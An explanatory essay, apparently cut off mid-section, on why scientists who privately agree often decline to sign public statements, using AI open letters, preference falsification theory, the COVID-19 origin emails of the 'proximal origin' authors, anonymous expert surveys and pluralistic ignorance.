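# Why scientists who privately agree decline to sign public statements

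## What a signature shows and what a missing one leaves open

A public statement is an open letter, petition or declaration that its organisers publish with the names, or at least the number, of the people who endorse it. Scientists have signed such statements on research funding, climate change, nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence (AI), usually to show governments and the public that a view has expert support. Most of the field usually does not sign. Some non-signers disagree with the text, some never saw it, and others agree in private but keep their names off it. Agreeing in private means that a person would say they agree with the statement's claim if no one could link the answer to them. Readers who use the list of names to measure expert opinion miss the people who agree in private and cannot tell from the list how many there are.

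### From draft to headline

A small group or an advocacy organisation normally writes a public statement before looking for signers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, did this with its "pause letter" of March 2023. The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), who interviewed early signers for *Why They're Worried*, report that the institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publication. It did not consult them on the wording, so they could only sign the letter as written or decline.

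Who gets invited to sign depends on whom the organisers know and who controls the mailing lists. In March 2025, about 1,900 of the more than 6,300 members of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine signed an open letter against the Trump administration's treatment of science. Randy Schekman, a biologist who signed, said the Academies' leaders had discouraged the organisers from using the official lists (Molteni, 2025, *Nearly 2,000 top researchers call on Trump administration to halt 'assault'*). Members passed the letter to one another instead, and many never received it.

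Organisers then have to check the names. The pause letter first appeared with signatures from people impersonating OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop Dangerous AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. The Future of Life Institute removed them and held back new names while it checked each one. On its current letters, it verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has someone review every entry. It marks a signature as "verified" only after direct contact with the signer or a public declaration by them. Researchers who sign through the Leiden Declaration's *Sign the Declaration* page use either an ORCID iD, a standard identifier for researchers, or a single-use link that the organisers email to them. Without such checks, false names get through. *Neutralizing misinformation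 through inoculation*, a paper on climate misinformation, reports that 12 of the 105 listed signers of the 1995 Leipzig Declaration, which disputed the consensus on climate change, denied having signed it. Some organisers also choose whose names to print. The Center for AI Safety set a minimum standing for signers listed under its 2023 statement on AI extinction risk.

Reporters usually give a few famous names and a total. Kahn (2023) put both in a headline, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, led with the number, then mentioned the chief executive and chief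 scientists among the signers, and quoted the head of a watchdog group who saw "such strong consensus" in the list.

A total like this doesn't show how many people could have signed. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces Andrew Trask's count from the first evening, when 1,095 of roughly 26,000 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, or about 4 per cent. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, so they are rough, and they include people who do no research. A share this small doesn't establish a consensus, but nor does it show that the other 96 per cent object.

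Who the total counts can also change as it grows. At the launch of a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* reported that "more than 850 public figures" had signed. By its next newsletter, the Future of Life Institute, which ran the statement, had almost 65,000 signatures, mostly from the public, and it invited readers to add their own.

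### What a signer agrees to

A person who signs a statement reports a belief, endorses a particular wording or remedy, and publicly joins the other signers, though readers tend to notice only the belief.

Interviews with signers of the pause letter show that people can sign a statement while disagreeing with much of it. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signers, heard from 37 and spoke to 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought that the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and one anonymous signer had not read all of it. The respondents shared a belief that AI development was moving too fast and a wish to make developers, regulators or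 the public pay attention. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, said he weighed the document up and found that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". With only 37 volunteers, the study cannot establish what share of all the signers had such reservations.

A researcher can agree with a claim (AI development is going too fast), with a text (laboratories should pause for six months) or with the act of signing (adding my name will do some good), and can hold any of these views without the others. Vardi accepted the claim and the act but rejected most of the text. Someone can also accept a text but be reluctant to sign it. An economist writing in Marginal Revolution's *Economists’ petitions* (2010) had signed petitions once or twice but generally disliked doing so, partly from not understanding "the game I am playing", a reluctance unrelated to the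 subject of any particular petition.

A signature may also reflect who else is signing. *Economist Petitions* covers 35 petitions that circulated among US economists between 1994 and 2009, with 6,030 signers in all. It sorts most of the petitions by whether they would extend or restrict economic liberty, and finds that almost all the active signers leaned heavily toward one group or the other. Consistent convictions would produce that pattern, but so would a habit of signing what one's allies sign, and the lists alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

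Drafters take all this into account when choosing their wording. According to thezvi, *Pacing the Frontier* drew so many senior names because it asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, used the word "pacing" where earlier letters had used "pause", and left the full scale of the danger unstated. People with quite different estimates of that danger could all sign it, so the list of signatories is a poorer guide to what any one of them believes.

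### The arithmetic of a short list

Three quantities determine how many names a statement collects:

share who sign = share asked × share of those asked who agree with the text × share of those agreeing who will be named

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, the organisers of a statement ask 500 to sign it. Of those 500, 200 (40 per cent) agree with the text, and a quarter of those 200 are willing to sign. The statement appears with 50 names, 5 per cent of the field, but other circumstances could have produced the same number.

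| Researchers asked | Of those, agree with the text | Of those agreeing, will be named | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 (40%) | 25% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 100% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 6.25% | 50 |
| 100 | 50 (50%) | 100% | 50 |

In the second row, the signers are a small minority of the field and include everyone who agrees. In the third, they are a small part of a large majority who agree. The last row leaves the most uncertainty, because the organisers asked only 100 people and nobody knows what the other 900 think. If none of those 900 agrees, private agreement across the field is 5 per cent; if all of them do, it is 95 per cent. Even in the first row, the true figure could be anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent, unless the organisers chose their 500 at random, which organisers rarely do. A reader who has only the 50 names, and who assumes that signers agree with what they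 sign, can conclude that at least 5 per cent of the field agrees, but cannot set an upper limit.

That assumption is a little generous, because the formula doesn't account for people like Vardi, who sign a text they mostly reject. Where there are many of them, even the 5 per cent is too high.

The National Academies letter illustrates the first factor. Its 1,900 signers made up about 30 per cent of the membership, but no one has published how many members received it. If the letter reached everyone, about 30 per cent of those asked signed it, but if it reached only half of them, the figure is about 60 per cent, and a reader would judge the mood among members very differently.

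Evidence on the third factor is also scarce, but some comes from organisers who accept anonymous endorsements. In June 2025 staff of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency for medical research, sent their director a protest against cuts, the Bethesda Declaration. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hundreds of NIH members condemn research cuts* reported that 92 of them signed by name and another 250 endorsed it anonymously for fear of retaliation. Of the staff known to agree, 27 per cent gave their names. The true share can only have been lower, because the count misses anyone who agreed but did not trust even the anonymous option. A first-day copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones, so at most 76 per cent of those who agreed gave their names. Much of the difference is probably that the NIH staff were criticising their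 own agency's leadership, while many of the AI employees were signing a statement their own executives had also signed.

Fear is only one reason for a low third factor. *Actions speak louder than words*, a paper in favour of scientific activism, cites a survey of almost 2,000 UK academics in which a majority said they were not involved because they lacked time, although many supported activism in principle. The finding applies only partly to signing letters, which takes far less time than organising a protest, but a scientist too busy to read the email asking for a signature will still be missing from the list.

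The second and third factors are hard to distinguish from outside. *Comparing demographics of signatories to public letters on diversity* (2019) examined rival letters among mathematicians. Signers of the letter that stressed diversity and social justice had varying levels of job security. The letter that stressed open debate drew mostly people whom the study inferred to be white men in secure posts at research-intensive universities. The signatures alone do not show whether mathematicians in secure posts held the second view more often, or whether others also held it but did not feel safe enough to sign.

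### Evidence about private opinion

Claims that many more scientists agree in private often come from the people who want their signatures. The Academies members wrote in their letter, reprinted in Scientific American's *Top U.S. Scientists Speak Out against ‘Climate of Fear’ Wrecking U.S. Research*, that most researchers had kept silent to avoid antagonising the administration and endangering their funding. Richard Aslin, who helped write the letter, told Ables, in *Some 1,900 scientists accuse Trump of ‘wholesale assault’ on science*, that some who declined to sign had worried about retribution. This is quite believable, but if they gave that reason to the organisers, they were talking to colleagues who wanted their signatures, and fear is an easier excuse to give such a colleague than disagreement. Agreement expressed this way is also not private in the strict sense, because the listener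 knows who is speaking.

Outsiders have even less evidence of what scientists think. Some people may say in public the opposite of what they believe, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification, and their public record is then misleading. Asking scientists what their colleagues believe isn't a reliable check either, because a whole group can share the same mistaken idea of what its members think (pluralistic ignorance).

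Better evidence depends on how well the person answering is protected. People often use "anonymous" and "confidential" loosely, but an answer is anonymous if no one can link it to the person who gave it, and confidential if the collector could make the link but promises not to. By this standard, many "anonymous" signatures are confidential, because an organiser who has checked that an unnamed signer works at the NIH generally knows who the signer is.

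Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, show how much work it takes to make a survey anonymous. They asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions how far they agreed with a single statement, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Each scientist received a unique voting token, which stopped outsiders from voting and insiders from voting twice. Each answer was recorded with only an institution and a broad field, for example "Durham, Physicist, Strongly Agree". The software engineers could see who had voted until the team deleted the tokens after four weeks. If every chemist at a university gave the same answer, anyone could still work out what each of them had said, so the team left out any field with fewer than ten scientists at an institution. About a third of those invited, 6,807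 people, replied. Even with anonymity, the survey could not show what the other two thirds thought, and if their views differed from those of the people who answered, the result suffers from nonresponse bias.

An experiment can measure the effect of being named. Researchers would randomly split a group in half and ask everyone to endorse the same text. They would tell one half that endorsers' names will be published and promise the other half anonymity. If 40 per cent endorse the text anonymously and 10 per cent do so by name, then about a quarter of those who agree are willing to be named, as in the invented field above. The method relies on people believing the promise of anonymity.

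A scientific society can get nearly the same result with a secret ballot, since it asks every member and hides every vote. But members still vote on one particular wording, and a low turnout again leaves the views of many members unknown.

The remaining sources concern individuals. After retiring or changing jobs, scientists sometimes disclose what they thought during a controversy. They have less to lose by then, but they also know how the controversy turned out, and people tend to remember having more doubts than they did. Private messages that someone leaks, or that a court or legislature releases, were written without that hindsight. They cover only a handful of people, whoever released them may have picked the most striking, and even in a private email the writer is addressing a colleague whose opinion counts. But they let a reader compare a scientist's public words with what the same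 scientist wrote privately that week.

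## Preference falsification, tested on the origin of COVID-19

In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, a small group of virologists discussed the origin of the new virus by email and on Slack while writing a paper about it. *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2* became one of the best-known papers of the pandemic. Many of the virologists' messages are now public, so readers can compare them with the paper. Critics say the virologists put their names to a conclusion they did not hold, while the virologists say new evidence changed their minds. The critics are alleging a form of preference falsification, an idea Timur Kuran developed to explain why governments that look secure can fall within weeks.

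### Public and private preferences

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) defines a person's private preference as the position they would take in a secret ballot, and their public preference as the position they convey to other people. Someone falsifies a preference when the two differ because of the rewards or punishments they expect from others. Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" in 1987 and developed it most fully in his 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*.

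Kuran wrote mainly about people misrepresenting what they want, such as a change of government. He uses a separate term, knowledge falsification, for misrepresenting what one knows or believes to be true. The two usually go together, since a person who pretends to like a policy also has to pretend to believe the facts that support it. The origin of a virus is a question of fact, so strictly speaking, the virologists are accused of knowledge falsification, but the incentives are the same.

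In the 1995 book, a person deciding what to express in public weighs three sources of utility, the economist's word for whatever a person values:

- Intrinsic utility comes from the outcome, meaning what society ends up deciding. A virologist might care whether governments tighten the rules on laboratory research.
- Reputational utility comes from how others respond to the view expressed. Colleagues, funders and journalists can all reward a scientist or make life difficult.
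- Expressive utility comes from speaking truthfully. People who misrepresent themselves pay for it in discomfort or lost self-respect.

The 1989 model leaves out the first of these. One citizen among millions has almost no influence on whether a regime survives, so Kuran assumes that people take the outcome as given and choose their words for personal reasons. If x is the private preference and y the public one, the person picks the y that maximises

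V(y) = R(y) + N(y, given x)

R is reputational utility, which rises with the number of people who publicly take the same side, because people on the same side give each other company, support and a sense of importance. N is the utility of integrity, which falls as y moves away from x. The people with the strongest convictions therefore resist pressure longest. Kuran uses this to explain why some supporters of the Shah of Iran stayed loyal at great personal risk even after he had lost power.

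The 1989 model leaves out any wish to influence the outcome, which makes sense for a crowd but less so for a few eminent scientists. Five virologists writing an early, authoritative paper on the origin of a pandemic could reasonably expect to influence governments. If one of them softened a conclusion to avoid a diplomatic crisis, the model would not account for that motive.

Falsification is also easy to confuse with self-censorship. A scientist who thinks a laboratory accident likely but declines every interview is self-censoring. The same scientist would be falsifying if they told a reporter that an accident is implausible. Either way, the public hears less doubt than exists, but only falsification involves a false statement about what the scientist believes.

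Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German pollster, described another route to silence in the 1970s. In her "spiral of silence", people fear isolation and watch which opinions are gaining support. Those who think their side is losing speak less, which makes their side look weaker and silences more of them. To test this, she asked people whether they would discuss a subject with a stranger on a long train journey. Her theory covers only whether people speak up, while Kuran's also covers people who actively support what they dislike and allows for any kind of reward or punishment. Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski pooled 66 studies in 2018 and found only a weak correlation, about 0.1, between people seeing opinion as favourable to their view and being willing to speak.

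An honest change of mind looks the same as falsification to anyone who has only an early private remark and a later public one. A virologist who suspects a lab accident in February and dismisses it in print in March may have learned something in between. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the virologist privately thought in March.

### How one person can end a silence

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had described the basic mechanism in 1978, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. If these thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person starts, the second follows, and eventually everyone riots. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person riots. The crowds differ only in one person's threshold, but an observer would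 take the first for a mob and the second for peaceful citizens with a lone troublemaker.

Kuran derived the thresholds from the conflict between reputation and integrity. Suppose a researcher who dissents alone loses 10 units of reputation, and the loss shrinks by one unit for every tenth of the field that dissents. If she loses 7 units of self-respect by staying quiet, she will speak once 30 per cent of the field has spoken. If something angers her and the loss from silence rises to 8, her threshold drops to 20 per cent. Nobody else can see that change until she acts on it.

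*Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran's paper on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, uses a hypothetical society of ten people as an example. Each person has a threshold, which is the percentage of the society that must already oppose the government publicly before that person will do so too.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold before (%) | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
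| Threshold after (%) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

At the start, person 1 opposes the government regardless of what others do, so public opposition stands at 10 per cent. Person 2 would join only if opposition reached 20 per cent, and so stays loyal, as does everyone after that. The situation is stable, and an outsider would see a popular government with one eccentric opponent.

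Then person 2 has a bad experience with an official, and their threshold falls from 20 per cent to 10. Ten per cent already oppose the government, so person 2 joins, which raises opposition to 20 per cent. That is enough for person 3, who raises it to 30. Each new opponent brings the total to exactly the next person's threshold, until nine of the ten are in opposition and only person 10, whose threshold is 100 per cent, has not joined.

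Kuran then changes only person 3's threshold, from 20 to 30. The same bad experience still moves person 2 into opposition, but nobody follows, and opposition stops at 20 per cent. A government could not tell which of the two societies it faced, because before the incident both have one public opponent and nine public supporters.

A silence like this can break without anyone changing their views. If the original ten people came to believe, even wrongly, that 20 per cent were already in opposition, persons 2 and 3 would both join, and the others would follow in sequence, up to person 9. In a similar case in the 1989 paper, with a continuous population, public opposition stays at zero as long as people expect it to be below 20 per cent. If an event convinces them that it is higher, opposition rises to 100 per cent.

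Kuran expects revolutions to surprise even their leaders, because they depend heavily on small differences that nobody can see. He notes that the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure in September 1977, 16 months before he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini was publicly promising the monarchy's collapse while telling close associates that the Shah would survive.

After the event, the outcome seems inevitable. People who changed sides late claim to have been early dissenters, and historians notice the grievances that fit the result. Kuran admires Alexis de Tocqueville's history of the French Revolution because Tocqueville relied almost entirely on documents written before 1789.

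### Can the theory be wrong?

The chief objection to Kuran's theory is that nobody observes private preferences, so the theory can explain any outcome. A regime's fall can be explained by hidden discontent, and its survival by either contentment or a chance gap in people's thresholds for joining the opposition. Similarly, both silence and loud agreement among scientists can always be read as signs of suppressed dissent.

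Kuran grants that the charge has "some validity" but replies that researchers lack data on private preferences partly because they have had no theory that called for such data. Pollsters can develop ways to measure these preferences, and he points to work at Noelle-Neumann's own institute in Allensbach. His 1991 paper used confidential surveys that communist governments had kept secret, including some by a youth research institute in Leipzig. The surveys recorded more private doubt than people voiced in public, and a steep fall in support after 1985. Kuran also predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise people, and has said that a theory that reliably forecast their timing would refute this prediction.

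That is a good reply where a private record exists. Without one, preference falsification is only a possibility, and computer models cannot confirm it. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) used simulated populations to test Kuran's account of why cascades are possible but rare, which required a more precise version of the theory. Such work can show that the mechanism is coherent, but not that a particular group of quiet people is hiding anything. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us*, observes that cascade theories are well suited to simulation, and complains that popular accounts of the Arab Spring left out important parts of Granovetter's model. Macy and Evtushenko, who revisited the threshold model, address the opposite situation, in which a group with plenty of willing members stays inactive because nobody goes first.

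For the virologists there is a private record, although it is partial and comes largely from people who were looking for wrongdoing.

### What the virologists wrote, January to April 2020

"The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2" had five authors: Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research in California, Andrew Rambaut of the University of Edinburgh, Ian Lipkin of Columbia University, Edward Holmes of the University of Sydney and Robert Garry of Tulane University. Journalists and campaigners obtained some of their emails under freedom-of-information law from 2021. A US House subcommittee later obtained their Slack messages, and journalists published them in July 2023.

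On 31 January, Andersen wrote to Anthony Fauci, who ran the US government's institute for infectious diseases. He said that some features of the virus "(potentially) look engineered" and that he, Holmes, Garry and another colleague found the genome "inconsistent with expectations from evolutionary theory". He added that they had more analysis to do and that their opinions could still change.

**1 and 2 February.** Jeremy Farrar, then director of the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, held a conference call with Fauci and a group of virologists. Some of them were bothered by two features of the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. The receptor-binding domain, which attaches to human cells, seemed to fit them unusually well. The virus's closest known relatives also lacked its furin cleavage site, a short insertion that helps it infect cells. Garry wrote afterwards that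 he could not think of a "plausible natural scenario" for the insertion. In the group's Slack channel, Andersen called a laboratory escape "so friggin' likely" because researchers in Wuhan were already doing that kind of work.

On 2 February Rambaut wrote that he expected a "shit show" if anyone serious accused China of even an accidental release. He suggested the group say that, without evidence of a specifically engineered virus, they could not distinguish natural evolution from an escape and so were "content with ascribing it to natural processes". Andersen thought this reasonable, and said he hated bringing politics into science but that it was impossible to avoid.

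On 4 February, Farrar reported in an email that Holmes was 60:40 in favour of a laboratory origin and that he himself was at 50:50. The same day, Andersen commented on a letter that other scientists were drafting for the US National Academies, telling them that the data "conclusively show" that nobody had engineered the virus, whether for basic research or to do harm.

On 8 February, Andersen wrote to colleagues that the group had been trying to disprove any kind of laboratory theory, but that the evidence was not conclusive enough for high confidence in any of the main explanations.

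On 19 February, *The Lancet* published a statement by 27 scientists in support of their Chinese colleagues. They wrote that they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". Farrar signed the statement, but none of the five authors did.

On 20 February, after *Nature* had turned down the proximal origin paper, Andersen replied to the editor that the new coronavirus sequences from pangolins did not help to refute a laboratory origin. He said scientists had to take that theory seriously and not dismiss it as a conspiracy theory.

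On 17 March 2020, *Nature Medicine* published "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2". The paper concluded that the virus was not a laboratory construct or deliberately manipulated, and added, "we do not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible." It also said that more data could shift the balance of evidence towards another hypothesis.

On 16 April, a month after publication, Andersen told his co-authors on Slack that he was "still not fully convinced that no culture was involved", meaning that someone might have grown the virus in laboratory cells. He also wrote that they could not fully rule out engineering for basic research.

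### A change of mind or a public front

Andersen and Garry told the House subcommittee in July 2023 that the authors had taken a laboratory origin seriously, then abandoned it after looking harder, as scientists should. Andersen's first email to Fauci had warned that their views might change. Both men denied that Fauci or Francis Collins, then head of the National Institutes of Health, had told them what to conclude. The subcommittee's Democrats, who had the same documents, found no evidence that either official had organised a cover-up.

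The authors can also say what changed their minds. The receptor-binding domain had seemed suspicious because no known relative of the virus had one like it. Then researchers found coronaviruses in smuggled pangolins with the same six key amino acids, so the design had evidently arisen naturally at least once. The domain also bound human cells in a way that existing computer models would not have rated as the best, which made a human designer less likely. Nobody had found traces in the virus of any genetic backbone that laboratories were known to use. The furin cleavage site remained unexplained, but other coronaviruses have similar sites, and the authors thought that the sugar molecules predicted to sit beside it suggested evolution in an animal with an immune system. On this account, the Slack messages were loose talk between colleagues trying out ideas before testing them.

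Critics, including the subcommittee's Republican majority, point to the timing. Andersen told Fauci that the virus might be engineered, and four days later he told the National Academies group that the data conclusively excluded engineering. That same day, Farrar counted Holmes as leaning towards a laboratory origin. The pangolin viruses could explain the receptor-binding domain, but they had no furin cleavage site. Nor could the pangolin evidence exclude an accident with a natural virus that researchers had collected or grown in cells but never engineered. Andersen made much the same point to *Nature*'s editor on 20 February, yet the published paper ruled out every type of laboratory scenario. In April he was again unsure about two of those scenarios. The critics also have written evidence of a motive, since Rambaut had proposed attributing the virus to nature partly because of the consequences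 of saying anything else.

Andersen and his co-authors are most persuasive on deliberate engineering. They had specific reasons to suspect it, and they sounded less alarmed in their messages as new evidence removed one of those reasons and weakened others. In April, Andersen still could not exclude engineering, but he considered it a remote possibility, and a scientist can keep checking an explanation he thinks is probably wrong.

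The paper's broader sentence, on "any type of laboratory-based scenario", is harder to defend. In the weeks before and after publication, Andersen, the lead author, was writing privately that such scenarios were serious or that he could not exclude them. It looks as though his view really had moved towards a natural origin, but the paper overstated his confidence. That meets part of Kuran's definition, since the public view was firmer than the private one. The definition also requires that social consequences caused the gap, and the evidence for that is one message from Rambaut and Andersen's agreement with it, six weeks before publication. Haste and a wish to be clear would also make authors write too firmly. The messages contain much more evidence about Andersen than about the other four authors, and Lipkin appears in them very little.

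Rambaut's message also shows why it matters that the model leaves out the outcome. He was worried about the consequences of accusing China, some of which would have fallen on other people. Concern for one's own reputation and concern about starting an international row lead to the same cautious sentence, and the two can't be separated in his message.

### Two letters with opposite messages

Farrar's signature on the *Lancet* statement is similarly puzzling. He put the odds of a natural origin at 50:50 on 4 February, and two weeks later signed the statement, which condemned "conspiracy theories" about a non-natural origin. He may have changed his mind, as he has since said he did. Or he may have taken "conspiracy theories" to mean talk of a bioweapon, and signed mainly to support Chinese scientists under attack. As with many signers of the 2023 pause letter on AI, we cannot tell from his signature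 what he believed that day.

Peter Daszak, who organised the statement, ran EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation that had passed US government money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The campaign group US Right to Know obtained his emails. On 6 February Daszak proposed to Ralph Baric, a leading coronavirus researcher who had collaborated with the Wuhan institute, that neither of them should sign, to distance the statement from themselves. Baric agreed that their names would look self-serving. Daszak eventually signed, but Baric did not. The emails show a tactical reason for Baric's absence, which someone counting signatures could have mistaken for doubt about the text. *The Lancet* originally printed the statement with a declaration of no competing interests, and in June 2021 published a fuller disclosure from Daszak.

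In May 2021, fifteen months after the *Lancet* statement, *Science* published a letter in which 18 scientists wrote that accidental release and natural spillover "both remain viable" and called for a proper investigation. Baric signed this one, as did Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who later published some of the main evidence that the pandemic began at a Wuhan animal market. Pamela Bjorkman, a structural biologist who also signed, later said that she had always assumed a natural origin and had hoped the letter would bring more money for finding viruses in animals. The letter helped make the laboratory hypothesis respectable, but its text did not require signers to favour that hypothesis, and at least one of them did not.

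One of the organisers, the molecular biologist Alina Chan, told NBC News that scientists had stayed quiet in 2020 because they were afraid of being associated with Donald Trump, who was promoting the laboratory theory, and of becoming "a tool for racists". If she is right, Trump's departure from office in January 2021 made it less risky to speak, and the letter reduced the risk further for anyone who agreed. This fits the threshold model. So does the pace of events that May, when President Biden ordered an intelligence review and Facebook stopped removing claims that people had made the virus. But scientists who had never hidden their views could also have signed in response to new information. In March, a joint study by the World Health Organization and China had called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely", and the organisation's director-general had said that the question needed more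 investigation.

No cascade like the one among Kuran's ten people followed. Discussion of a laboratory origin became normal, and some scientists publicly supported it, but most virologists who spoke publicly continued to support a natural origin. Either other scientists were still hiding their views in 2021 (several on both sides had received abuse and threats by then), or there was no hidden majority. An anonymous survey can help decide between these explanations.

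### Asking the experts anonymously

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, published the first systematic survey of expert opinion on the origin of COVID-19 in February 2024. According to Medical Brief, the philosopher John Halstead had the idea while making a documentary, when he found plenty of claims about what most experts thought but "no hard data". For the survey, reported in *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024) invited 1,138 people, mostly virologists and epidemiologists, with some specialists in biosafety and evolutionary genetics. They set the number from each region according to its scientific output in the relevant fields.

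The researchers designed the survey with fear of exposure in mind. Participants registered separately to be paid, and the platform prevented even the team from matching answers to people. The researchers excluded countries rated "not free" by Freedom House, a US organisation that grades political liberty, because governments there might monitor or punish participants. That removed China and Russia. The questions did not ask about the conduct of any country or institution, and the scenarios appeared in random order.

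Usable answers came from 168 people in 47 countries, 15 per cent of those invited. On average, they gave a natural origin a probability of 77 per cent and a research-related accident 21 per cent. The median for a natural origin was 90 per cent, higher than the average because a minority gave low estimates.

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Respondents who thought a natural origin more than 50% likely | about 4 in 5 |
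| Respondents who gave other origins a chance of 50% or more | about 1 in 5 |
| Respondents who put a natural origin at 96% or higher | 42 of 168 |
| Respondents who put a natural origin at 5% or lower | 3 of 168 |
| No further research on the origin needed | 12% |
| Well studied, but some more research would help | 37% |
| Major gaps remain | 51% |

The 21 per cent and the 1 in 5 are easy to confuse. The 21 per cent is the average probability that respondents gave to an accident, including small probabilities from those who firmly expected a natural origin. The 1 in 5 is the share of respondents who thought the chance of something other than natural spillover was at least 50 per cent. Some of them were undecided, so fewer than 1 in 5 were convinced that an accident was the cause.

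Survey respondents, who could answer without risk to their reputations, mostly favored a natural origin, as virologists had in public. These results suggest that the public majority for a natural origin in 2024 matched a private one, contrary to the critics' broadest claim that the field privately believes in a laboratory leak and will not admit it.

The public statements of 2020 look too certain beside these answers. Only a quarter of respondents gave a natural origin a probability of 96 per cent or higher, roughly the level needed to call every laboratory scenario implausible. The *Science* letter, which had 18 signatories, is closer to the anonymous answers than the *Lancet* statement, which had 27. Most respondents leaned towards a natural origin, but 88 per cent wanted more research, and many considered an accident a real possibility. The comparison is approximate, because someone can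 want more research without thinking the two explanations equally strong.

The survey's date also limits what we can infer from it about 2020. By 2024 the respondents had seen several years of further evidence, including Worobey's work on the market. A scientist who privately put the odds of a natural origin at 50:50 in February 2020 could sincerely have put them at 90 per cent by then. The researchers also didn't ask a second group to answer under their own names, so they couldn't measure how much anonymity changed the answers.

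Nonresponse is the larger worry. If the 168 were a random sample, the share of everyone invited who give another origin at least a 50 per cent chance would probably be between about 14 and 26 per cent. But they chose to take part, and 970 others did not. That minority would make up half of everyone invited only if it included about 55 per cent of the 970, compared with 19 per cent of those who answered. A difference that large is unlikely, but a smaller one, enough to make the minority a tenth or a third, is quite possible. Scientists who suspect an accident may have been more likely to respond because they were keen to register their view at last, or less likely because they distrusted the promise of anonymity.

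Virologists put the probability of a natural origin at 82 per cent on average, and epidemiologists at 72. Ackerman and colleagues report that the difference was not statistically significant. Critics would predict a difference in this direction, because virologists have more to lose if a laboratory caused the pandemic. But virologists also know more about how viruses evolve, which could produce the same gap without any pressure.

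Experts may also have considered a narrower range of evidence than the public debate covers. Seth Baum, who co-wrote the survey, told the German broadcaster DW that a laboratory leak "starts to seem more plausible" when other, non-scientific intelligence is included. At a US Senate hearing in June 2024, Ebright (2024), a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, relied on such circumstantial evidence, noting that the outbreak began in the city with the world's largest collection of bat coronaviruses related to SARS. Koblentz (2024), a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told the same hearing that natural spillover was the most likely cause but that he could not rule out a laboratory. By then scientists could take either position before Congress under their own names, which few had been willing to do in the spring of 2020.

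Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports the forecasts of people who had no career in virology to protect. More than 50 forecasters with strong records of prediction began debating the pandemic's origin online in December 2023. Together they put the probability of a natural origin at 74 per cent, three points below the experts' average. If professional loyalty were distorting the experts' anonymous answers, the gap would probably be wider, although the forecasters relied largely on evidence that virologists had collected and published.

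## Pluralistic ignorance: misjudging what colleagues think

In Kuran's threshold model, a person decides whether to speak based on how many others already have. Most scientists in a field have usually said nothing, so their colleagues have to guess what they think. If most guess wrong in the same direction, the result is pluralistic ignorance, a shared mistake about what most of one's own group privately thinks.

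The psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport introduced the term "pluralistic ignorance" in 1931, in a study of students at Syracuse University. Many fraternity members said that they would personally admit students from minority groups, but that the other members would object. So many said this that they must have overestimated how many others would object.

Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published the best-known test of pluralistic ignorance in 1993. They asked 132 Princeton undergraduates to rate, from 1 to 11, how comfortable they were with the drinking habits of students there, and then how comfortable the average student was. The students rated their own comfort at 5.3 on average and the average student's at 7.0. In a representative sample the two numbers should match, because the average student's comfort is the average of what students feel. Some of the gap might come from students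 wanting to look responsible to a researcher, but later studies in the same paper found that the mistake had consequences. Over one term, men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly took to be the norm, though women's did not. After the university banned beer kegs, students who thought their view of the ban was unusual were less willing to collect signatures against it.

### Related errors

People also make what looks like the opposite mistake, the false consensus effect, in which they overestimate how many others share their view or would do as they do. In a 1977 study, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed guessed that 62 per cent of other students would agree too, while those who refused guessed that only 33 per cent would agree.

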